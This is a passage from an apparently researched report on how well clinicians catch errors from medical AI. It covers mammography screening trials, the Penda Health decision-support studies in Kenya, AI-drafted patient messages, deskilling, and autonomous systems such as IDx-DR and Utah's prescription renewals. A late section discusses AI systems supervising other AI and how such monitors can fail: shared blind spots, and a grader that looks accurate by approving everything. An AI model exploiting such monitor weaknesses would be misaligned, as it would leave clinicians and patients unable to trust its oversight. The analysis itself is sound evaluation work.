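With each breast counted separately, this produced 1,760 double readings. The first readers were wrong in 446, and the second readers corrected 213 of those errors, so *d* was 48%. The second readers also changed 68 of the 1,314 correct readings to wrong ones, so *w* was 5%. The error rate fell from 25.3% to 17.1%. But with the same *d* and *w*, a second reader would raise a 5% error rate to 7.5%. Most of the corrections removed false alarms, and the second readers found 20 of the 52 missed cancers.

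In half of the cases, the researchers told the second reader whether the first was an AI or a radiologist. This raised the rate of corrections from 13.6% to 19.1%. Second readers were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion if it came from the AI. Clear labelling of AI output therefore looks worthwhile and takes almost no effort, although the second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked. The study has an author from the AI's manufacturer.

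A second reader who can see the first opinion isn't independent. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that second readers in the UK programme agree more often with a first reader who is more experienced than they are, though it found no harm to the service's results. Hiding the first opinion would prevent this, but someone would then have to settle the disagreements.

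A second AI, such as the traffic light in the nudge trial, costs much less than a second radiologist, but it can make the same error as the first AI.

### Sending only uncertain cases to a human

Hospitals could also stop asking clinicians to check every case. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, based partly on an experiment with 227 radiologists. The AI outperformed 78% of them, but its help didn't improve their average accuracy because they gave its output too little weight. Help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while low-confidence AI advice did harm. Rajpurkar therefore suggested that the AI read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

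In the drafting example, radiologists would catch 108 omissions by reading only the 1,000 marked drafts, compared with 100 by reading all 10,000 without marks. This gain depends on the marks covering at least 56% of the omissions, and nobody would see the 80 omissions in unmarked drafts. The hospital would need to keep auditing a random sample of the unmarked drafts, because the share of omissions that the marks cover could fall without anyone noticing.

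A milder version still has a person read every case but sorts the queue. The viewer described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* can present all the examinations that the AI classifies as normal one after another, for faster reading. But readers are most likely to stop looking carefully during a long run of normal images.

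### Costs, and how far the evidence goes

Some of these measures take longer than they appear to. Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for a diagnosis alone, which adds about half a minute of reading. Fogliato and colleagues found that answering before seeing the AI's answer took no extra time, at about 190 seconds per image either way. In Everett and colleagues' trial, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case once the researchers excluded physicians who hadn't followed the procedure. For a doctor who consults the AI on 25 patients a day, that would add about 38 minutes a day.

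Clinicians can miss many more right answers by rejecting correct AI advice than by following wrong advice. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists were wrong and the AI was right in 1,384 cases, and they switched to the right answer in only 139 of them. In the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 487 times. They therefore missed 1,245 corrections and gave up 82 right answers, so a measure that encourages them to doubt the AI would address the smaller problem.

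Habituation is the least studied drawback of these measures. A traffic-light signal that works over six cases may no longer work after six hundred, once clinicians are used to it. Only one of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review followed clinicians' decisions with AI over time, and it did so for two weeks.

Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, and the evidence for most of the measures has the same limit:

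| Measure | What the evidence consists of |
|---|---|
| Second human reader | Records from routine breast screening; simulated reading |
| Sorted queue | Use in routine breast screening |
| Explanations, displayed confidence, own answer first, nudges | Written cases and simulated reading |
| Training | Written cases, mostly without an untrained group for comparison |
| AI alone on confident cases | Argument, based partly on a reading experiment |
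| Required reasons, inserted test cases | Argument |

None of the evidence in the table comes from a randomised trial in which clinicians used one of these measures on their own patients. A hospital that adopts one of them should therefore measure *d* and *w* with and without it, on different wards or in different weeks.

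## What happens in clinical practice

Studies in real clinics and screening programmes mostly find that care with AI is about as good as care without it, or somewhat better. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer find more cancers when they use AI. Primary care clinicians write better notes with it, but a randomised trial of more than 9,000 patients did not find that treatment failed less often when clinicians used it.

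Most of these studies compare clinicians who have AI with clinicians who don't, so they measure the effect of adding the software. They can't show how much harm the clinician prevented by checking the software, because nobody knows what would have happened if the AI had acted alone. Separating the software's effect from the clinician's requires results for the AI alone, the clinician alone and both together, and only a few studies come close to providing all three.

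### Screening with human readers

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI marked suspicious areas and sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading.

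Finding more cancers doesn't always help, because some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 women against 93. The true difference could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, but it did not show that the rate was lower.

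Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is:

**6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%**

Most of the increase in sensitivity comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 that radiologists found at screening, rather than from the 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If most of the extra cancers were harmless, sensitivity would have risen without much benefit to patients. However, it rose for invasive cancers and not for those that hadn't yet spread into surrounding tissue, so harmless cancers probably don't explain the whole increase.

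MASAI shows that, with AI, most mammograms need only one radiologist. It doesn't show what that radiologist contributes, since no group had its mammograms read by AI alone.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a non-randomised German study of 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer. The software tagged the least suspicious mammograms as normal. If it rated a mammogram highly suspicious but the radiologist judged it clear, a "safety net" alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

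Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The detection rates depend heavily on statistical adjustment, and the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms tagged normal and then switched to other software for the difficult ones, which left more cancers in the comparison group. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive, so overdiagnosis is a greater concern here than in MASAI. Some of the study's authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

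PRAIM also recorded what happened when the radiologist and the AI disagreed:

| | AI suspicious, radiologist's first opinion clear | AI normal, radiologists suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| What happened next | Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts and rejected 1,156 | All went to a consensus discussion |
| Women recalled | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers found | 204 | 20 |

Radiologists rejected the safety net's alerts slightly more than half the time. Nobody yet knows how often they were right, because a cancer missed by rejecting an alert may take two or three years to appear.

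The right-hand column is an unusually direct measure of what a human check adds. Among 154,891 mammograms that the AI had tagged normal, radiologists found 20 cancers, with 95 recalls for each cancer found. They spent an average of 39 seconds on such a mammogram. At that rate, reading them all twice would take about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours per cancer. The researchers calculated that without any human reading of these mammograms, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group (instead of 17.6%), and recalls would have been 15% lower. A screening programme can use these figures to decide whether finding 20 cancers justifies nearly 1,900 unnecessary recalls and the reading time, but the decision depends on values.

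The "normal" tag may also have weakened the check. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist reported with the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the software would have tagged normal. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36, but it found 20. This difference would be expected if the tag made readers less careful, though it could also be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their viewer. The AI group sent just as large a share of these mammograms to consensus, which counts against simple inattention.

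*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which each reader's contribution is easier to distinguish. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score could send the case to the consensus discussion even if neither radiologist was suspicious. Because all three opinions were independent, the researchers could compare different combinations on the same women. Two radiologists led to the detection of 250 cancers, the AI alone to 246, and the AI with one radiologist to 261. So the AI and the radiologist each picked up cancers the other missed. But the consensus discussion decided whom to recall under every combination, so even "AI alone" included a human check on its positive results.

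### Decision support during visits

Penda Health runs a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that uses a language model to check the officer's notes and suggest changes. Researchers have studied the tool three times, each time with a better study design.

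For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when clinicians still had to request the AI's advice. The physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. Clinicians kept out the other 48, or 42%. Few estimates of *d* come from real errors in patient care, and this one falls within the range from experiments with planted errors. The advice also fully removed a risk from the clinician's first notes in 118 encounters.

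Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 of the tool's responses and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, as the physicians' review suggests, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be about 1 in 3,000. Either the tool got worse or, more likely, the two groups had different standards for harm. A hospital that measures its AI's error rate should expect the result to depend a good deal on who reviews the responses.

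In 2025 Penda changed the tool so that it ran automatically. A green mark means no concern, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red pop-up requires the clinician to acknowledge it before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared about 40,000 visits to clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with or without this version. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. About 7 fewer visits in every 100 had a treatment error. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and co-wrote it.

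Korom and colleagues also have some of the best evidence that how clinicians respond to alerts matters. The software ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so the researchers could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert, so showing clinicians the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda then sped up the software, coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other. Treatment errors were 4% lower with AI in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 13% lower afterwards.

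So the same model in the same clinics seems to have become useful only when clinicians acted on its advice. But the coaching wasn't randomised, and the faster software probably helped too. In this case, the clinicians' role was to accept good advice rather than catch bad advice.

Patients didn't report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer.

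A randomised trial then tested whether patients did better with AI (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). In the trial, 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. However, some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one.

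Clinicians with AI again wrote better notes, and reviewers rated their diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate. Few primary care patients have a treatment that fails within two weeks, whatever the clinician does, so better decisions could be hard to detect by counting these failures. The trial also added no incentives for clinicians to use the tool, unlike the earlier study, so they may have acted on less of its advice.

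Michigan Public (2026) describes an impressive case in which a Nairobi clinical officer heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and credited the AI Consult software with the referral that confirmed a heart defect. The software could not listen to the chest, and the officer said she would have missed the problem on any other day, so the diagnosis seems to have required both the officer and the software.

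### A three-way comparison in Nigeria

A study in Kano, Nigeria, comes closest to isolating the human check in primary care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment, so the AI's advice did not affect the patient's care.

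The AI suggested about 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have moved the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. Health workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of those they followed moved the plan closer. Choosing at random would have given 53%, so their judgement added little on average.

The table is based on the published counts and shows changes towards the physician's plan minus changes away from it, per 100 patients. The health worker's original plan counts as zero.

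| Type of change | If the worker had followed every suggestion | Suggestions the worker actually followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | +6 | +10 |
| Laboratory tests | −12 | −4 |
| Advice to the patient | +21 | +10 |
| Recorded history and findings | +51 | +13 |
| All | +66 | +30 |

For prescriptions, health workers using the AI did better than they would have by keeping the original plan or accepting every AI suggestion. They followed 52% of the helpful suggestions and 35% of the unhelpful ones. For laboratory tests, they prevented much of the damage from the AI's suggestions but would have done better to ignore the AI. For advice and record-keeping, where the AI was mostly right, they lost at least half of the benefit. An average over all types of output can therefore hide the fact that human checking works well for prescriptions and badly for everything else.

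This comparison assumes that the physician was right and that every change matters equally. Another language model classified the suggestions, and the health workers knew they weren't treating real patients. Some errors had nothing to do with judging the advice. In one case, the AI's advice was to confirm a positive malaria test before giving treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

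Abaluck and colleagues also found that the improvement looked larger to reviewers who read only the records than to physicians who had examined the patients. For 59 selected patients, academic physicians working from the records found errors in 63% of the original plans and in about 16 percentage points fewer of the revised ones. The physicians who had examined the same patients saw an improvement of only about 4 points, which could be chance. The academic physicians may have known more, particularly about the long-term risks of high blood pressure. But AI can also make a plan look more complete on paper without making it much better for the patient. Both Kenyan studies that found better decisions relied on reviewers who read notes, so their results call for caution.

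### Whether overrides are right

Medical record software warned doctors about drug interactions and allergies long before language models existed. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues found that US outpatient clinicians overrode 53% of such alerts. Reviewers considered about half of the overrides appropriate, though the share varied widely between types of alert. The first Epic sepsis model gave seven false alerts for every correct one, so staff would have had similar reasons to ignore it.

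The Penda trial did the same kind of review for a language model. An expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The paper's summary doesn't break down the responses by rating, but only 82 alerts contained neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 150 of the 232 that clinicians ignored contained sound advice.

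The panel judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians ignored far fewer alerts than that, so at least 484 of the unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed the advice to some extent. The main problem was probably that they made one suggested change but left out another.

Some overrides that look wrong in the record may have been right for the patient. One clinician told Korom and colleagues that the tool marked injections red even when the notes said the patient was vomiting everything. The earlier Penda study also shows that alerts on some subjects deserved more attention than alerts on others. The table gives the share of visits in which physician reviewers found an error, by the colour of the last alert (including alerts that the clinician couldn't see).

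| Last alert | Diagnosis error | Treatment error | Error in tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

A red alert about treatment was a fairly good sign that something was wrong. For tests, the colour was uninformative, so a clinician would have lost little by ignoring red alerts. A third of visits marked green for treatment still contained a treatment error, which a clinician who took green as approval would have missed.

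### Messages and notes

When AI drafts a reply to a patient, the clinician who sends it is usually the only check. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this check in a simulation where 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. The physicians sent 35–45% of the erroneous drafts unedited.

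Four errors and 20 physicians are too few for a precise estimate, and no real patients were waiting for answers. The study also had no group that wrote replies without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have made fewer errors on their own.

Clinicians look more careful in actual use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used. But the pilots mostly measured how much text clinicians changed, so a friendlier greeting would count as an edit even if the doctor missed a wrong dose.

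Low use also limits the harm for now. Suppose 2% of drafts contain a serious error and clinicians catch a third of them. If a clinic answers 10,000 messages a year and uses the draft for 2,000, about 27 serious errors reach patients. If the drafts improve in style and clinicians use 8,000, the number rises to about 107 with the same error rate and quality of checking.

The time saved by AI-drafted replies to patients leaves little room for careful checking. A New York University study found that drafts shortened response times by 7%, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Looking up a single laboratory result could take that long. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, summarised by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, found that drafts could even add editing work. A hospital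 that justifies these tools by the time they save implicitly assumes that clinicians will not check much.

There is less evidence about notes that AI writes for a clinician to sign. Agweyu and colleagues mention a small randomised trial in Japan in which notes drafted by a language model and reviewed by the clinician were of higher quality than notes the clinician wrote alone, with similar accuracy. This supports using the tool, but it doesn't show what the review contributed. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the AI's draft, the signed note and a recording of the consultation, because someone who reads only the note can't tell whether it leaves out something the patient said, such as a mention of chest pain.

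### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on AI for long enough may become worse at the task, and so less able to notice the AI's mistakes or to work without it. The best-known evidence for this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025), which studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI for spotting polyps. It compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

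A fall of 6 percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). But the study compares two periods, and other things changed between them. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies, including those with AI, in the months after AI was introduced, up from 795 in a similar period before, so doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

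Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were experienced, and a few months is a short time to forget how to find polyps. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and so searched less actively when it was off. The difference matters to a hospital because a lost skill would need retraining, while a habit might disappear after a week of unaided work.

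A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI and then have all of them work without it. It would also need to follow them for longer, since the effect could grow or fade. Sánchez counts colonoscopy among the fields with the strongest evidence that AI helps while in use, so a hospital would have to weigh any loss of unaided skill against that benefit.

The Penda clinics may show the opposite. During Korom and colleagues' study, the share of AI group visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians apparently learned to avoid mistakes before the software pointed them out. They may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger red alerts. Because they had the AI throughout, the study doesn't show whether they would do as well without it. Penda could find out by hiding the alerts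 from some of these clinicians for a month while still recording them.

### Reported harm

Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions involving their devices to the FDA. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 about devices with machine learning. About 16% of the events involved harm to a patient. In 93% of events, the reported problem was with the device, most often with its input data, such as a poor image. Only 7% concerned how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm.

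*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 devices, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. Recalls correct faulty products, so the manufacturer may have nothing to recall if a radiologist overlooks a correct alert or assumes a scan is clear because no alert appeared.

Failures to catch AI errors can go unreported, so these figures don't show how often they happen. Suppose the CT tool and the radiologist both miss a bleed. The tool's stated sensitivity is 90%, so it is expected to miss some bleeds, and this miss isn't a malfunction. The hospital will probably record a reading error because the radiologist signed the report, and the doctor who finds the bleed two days later may not know that the hospital uses AI. An error in an AI-drafted message or note is even less likely to be reported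 to the FDA, because much of the software that drafts these isn't a regulated device.

Reporting systems can miss many errors. In the Penda study, physician reviewers found a treatment error in roughly half of the visits they examined, but staff filed 12 patient safety reports across all of the study's visits, which numbered about 40,000.

But those 12 reports were unusually informative because Penda had saved every alert. In the AI group, three patients might have avoided some or all of their harm if the clinician had seen and followed the software's advice. One was an infant with low oxygen who died after the software repeatedly recommended giving oxygen and re-examining the child's breathing. It isn't clear whether the clinician saw those alerts, because they didn't yet appear reliably and Penda wasn't tracking whether clinicians acknowledged them. In the group without AI, three more cases,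 including another death, had triggered red alerts that the software recorded but didn't show to anyone. An ordinary incident report would have described all six cases as clinical errors and left out the AI.

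## Systems that act without review of each case, and who is liable

A few medical AI products act before any clinician has reviewed the individual patient's result. One determines whether people with diabetes need to see an eye specialist, another writes the reports for normal chest X-rays, and Utah is testing software that may eventually renew prescriptions by itself. Clinicians instead decide which patients the software may handle and check a sample of what it did.

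### What takes the reviewer's place

The CT tool couldn't work this way in its present form. If the hospital let it report every unflagged scan as clear, the hospital would tell 50 patients a year that they had no bleed when they did.

To make this safer, the manufacturer could narrow the intended use to adults without a head injury or recent brain surgery. The software could reject blurred scans and refer every other scan to a radiologist unless it rated the scan as almost certainly clear. Suppose that each year it then reported a quarter of the 9,500 clear scans by itself and wrongly cleared one scan with a bleed. Radiologists would have 2,376 fewer scans to read.

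The hospital would also need to recheck a random sample of the automatic reports and agree in advance how many missed bleeds would make it switch the function off. These measures limit how many more bleeds the tool misses, but they can't help a patient whose bleed it has already missed.

### The diabetic-eye test

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first AI device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy (a retinal disease that can cause blindness) that is worse than mild. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no result.

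Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, enrolled 900 people at ten clinics. The software produced a result for 96% of the patients it could be judged on:

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refer | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Test again in 12 months | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

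This gives a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. About one in 23 of the patients the software classified as able to wait a year had the disease. That error rate would be unacceptable for a brain bleed, but retinopathy usually develops over years, so next year's test offers another chance to find it.

The labelling excludes many patients for whom waiting would be more dangerous. According to the FDA's 2018 announcement, clinics should not use the test on people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or on people who have had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. The labelling also excludes pregnant patients, because retinopathy can progress very quickly in pregnancy. The test doesn't look for other eye diseases, so patients still need ordinary eye examinations.

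The best later evidence is about access to screening. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to have the AI test during a clinic visit or to get a referral for an ordinary eye examination. The participants were aged 8 to 21, younger than the adults covered by the FDA's authorisation. Everyone in the AI group completed the test, while only 22% of the other group completed the eye examination. But only 16 of the 25 people with an abnormal AI result then went to an eye specialist. A clinic that uses the test therefore needs someone to follow up referrals, even though nobody needs to check the images.

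Accuracy can also be much lower outside a manufacturer's trial. In 2021 Lee and colleagues ran seven automated retinopathy systems on photographs of nearly 24,000 US veterans and found sensitivities from 51% to 86%. They didn't say which company's system had which result, so readers can't tell how well any particular product worked.

### Normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to radiologists.

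Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested the software on past X-rays of 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It correctly left 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays for radiologists, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. But it rated only 120 of the 429 normal ones as normal with enough confidence to report them by itself. It would also have reported the other 10 abnormal X-rays, making 130 in all, or 8.5% of the total.

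Even with 99.1% sensitivity, about one in 13 automatic "normal" reports was wrong, because most of these patients had abnormal X-rays. In a healthier population, a larger share of the automatic reports would be correct and the software would save more work. The radiologists had missed far more in their original reports, identifying only 72% of the abnormal X-rays as abnormal, though many of the misses were minor.

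The type of error matters as well as the number. In a 2024 study of another product, Plesner and colleagues set the software to miss as many abnormal X-rays as radiologists' reports did. Of 1,231 abnormal X-rays, the software missed 27 with critical findings and the reports missed 14. A hospital that required only equal sensitivity would have accepted nearly twice as many critical misses.

### Utah's prescription renewals

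Utah plans to remove case review in stages for Doctronic's AI system, which renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI system to do this, but Utah waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), sets out the procedure. Patients prove their identity and photograph a prescription label or pill bottle. The software looks up the latest prescription in a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If it can't read the label or match the name, it declines the request. It refers complicated cases and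 conflicting information to a physician, as patients and pharmacists can also request. The software may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

The list of drugs is broader than these limits suggest. Mello (2026), in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, counts 192 drugs. The list in the contract includes apixaban, a blood thinner whose dose can depend on kidney function, and flecainide, a heart drug that can cause dangerous rhythms in some patients. A patient for whom renewing either drug was safe last year may not be able to renew it safely now.

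The physician's part shrinks over three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before anything reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two differently, as a check of 10% of cases, which would greatly reduce the evidence available before phase three. The contract lists measures for judging each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. The state or the company can end the trial at any time, but the state has no rule for when to do so.

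In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. At these rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals per 1,000 requests, and about 22 of those would not be approved by either physician. In phase two, the pharmacy could dispense those 22 before any physician saw them.

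The AI referred the other 28% of requests to physicians, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. Doctronic told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more requests. That would save time, but the company would need to test the new setting, because the 91% agreement applies to the current one.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged the renewals on information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a recent hospital stay, the physicians might not know about it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' existing health records. Slides from the State of Utah list better record access among the later changes, along with an independent evaluation and the removal of one drug.

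About three months after launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses by deliberately misusing the system. The office rated the risk to typical users as low but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Even if 250 patients had no serious incident, the true rate could still be about one in 83.

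In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. State officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This answered the board's concern about current patients, but not its concern about what would happen once that review ended.

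After seven months the trial was still in phase one, but Utah has expanded its programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) describes pilots by three more companies and the involvement of two large health systems. The new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state has brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). In the acne pilot, AI will examine patients with mild-to-moderate acne and prescribe medication for a year (TechSpot, 2026, *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients*).

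### A language model around a fixed protocol

UpDoc's product, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025, limits the AI differently. According to Innolitics, a language model talks to the patient, but a fixed protocol determines the treatment, so the same inputs always produce the same decision. A clinician supervises.

Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023), a team that included UpDoc's chief executive, tested an earlier voice assistant of this kind in a trial of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust insulin. The assistant collected blood sugar readings by voice and gave dosing instructions under a protocol a clinician had prescribed. After eight weeks, 81% of its users had reached their blood sugar target, compared with 25% of patients under usual care. The trial was small, but it suggests that waiting for the next appointment can itself be harmful.

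With a fixed protocol, the manufacturer can test every dosing rule in advance, but errors can still arise in the conversation with the patient. If the patient says "118" and the software records "180", a correct protocol may recommend too much insulin. The software should therefore read the number back and reject implausible values, and the clinician should be able to see what the patient said.

### Software that supervises software

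If people can't review every case, other software might be able to. The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) runs a programme, ADVOCATE, that calls for AI agents to manage cardiovascular disease and a separate supervisory agent to monitor clinical agents in use. The FDA has raised a similar idea for monitoring products after they go on sale, and Doctronic's contract already provides for a language model to review every patient interaction.

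An AI supervisor doesn't get tired and can read every conversation. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prescription renewals are unsafe, and the supervisor catches 80 of them while wrongly stopping 2% of the safe ones. Physicians would have 278 cases to examine instead of 10,000. But if the supervisor is built on the same model as the prescribing system, the 20 unsafe renewals it misses could all have the same cause.

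An automated supervisor also needs to be checked. Innolitics has proposed that engineers and radiologists audit a language-model grader, with a target of accepting more than 95% of its judgments, and that a second model check the first. A high acceptance rate can mislead when errors are rare. If 2% of draft reports have an important omission, a grader that approves every draft is right 98% of the time but misses every omission. A better test would count how many known errors the grader finds.

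### Whether to keep the human check

The case for removing review is strongest when reviewers catch few errors and patients have to wait. Suppose AI handles 10,000 prescription renewals a month, 20 of them dangerous, and physicians catch a quarter of those. Review then protects 5 patients. If the wait causes 200 patients to run out of medicine and 5% of them are harmed, review harms 10. A company that lists the physician as a safeguard may also be falsely reassured and see less need to improve the software.

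Mello argues that the Utah trial deserves serious analysis because many patients struggle to reach a doctor or pay for a visit, and prescribers receive no payment for renewals that patients request by email. Without automatic renewals, these patients may go without their medicine.

However, even a weak check can help when something unexpected happens. Suppose an update makes the software ignore kidney results, and 500 of the month's renewals become dangerous. About 17 would come through on the first day. Physicians who reviewed every renewal but caught only a quarter of such errors would have a 99% chance of noticing at least one that day and could raise the alarm. If they reviewed only 5% of renewals each day, they would take about five days on average to notice one, and a review at the end of the month could come far too late.

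Removing the reviewer also moves work and risk to patients, who have to report side effects accurately and recognise when an answer seems wrong. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned Utah that human review could become occasional rather than continuous. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the licensing board to press for safeguards that preserve physician oversight.

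A sensible rule might be to remove case review only after measuring how many serious errors the review catches, over a period long enough to include software updates. The product would also need a safe fallback. An eye test can refer a patient to a specialist when its result is uncertain, but a system that renews heart medicine needs a physician who can respond before the pills run out.

### Following or overruling AI in court

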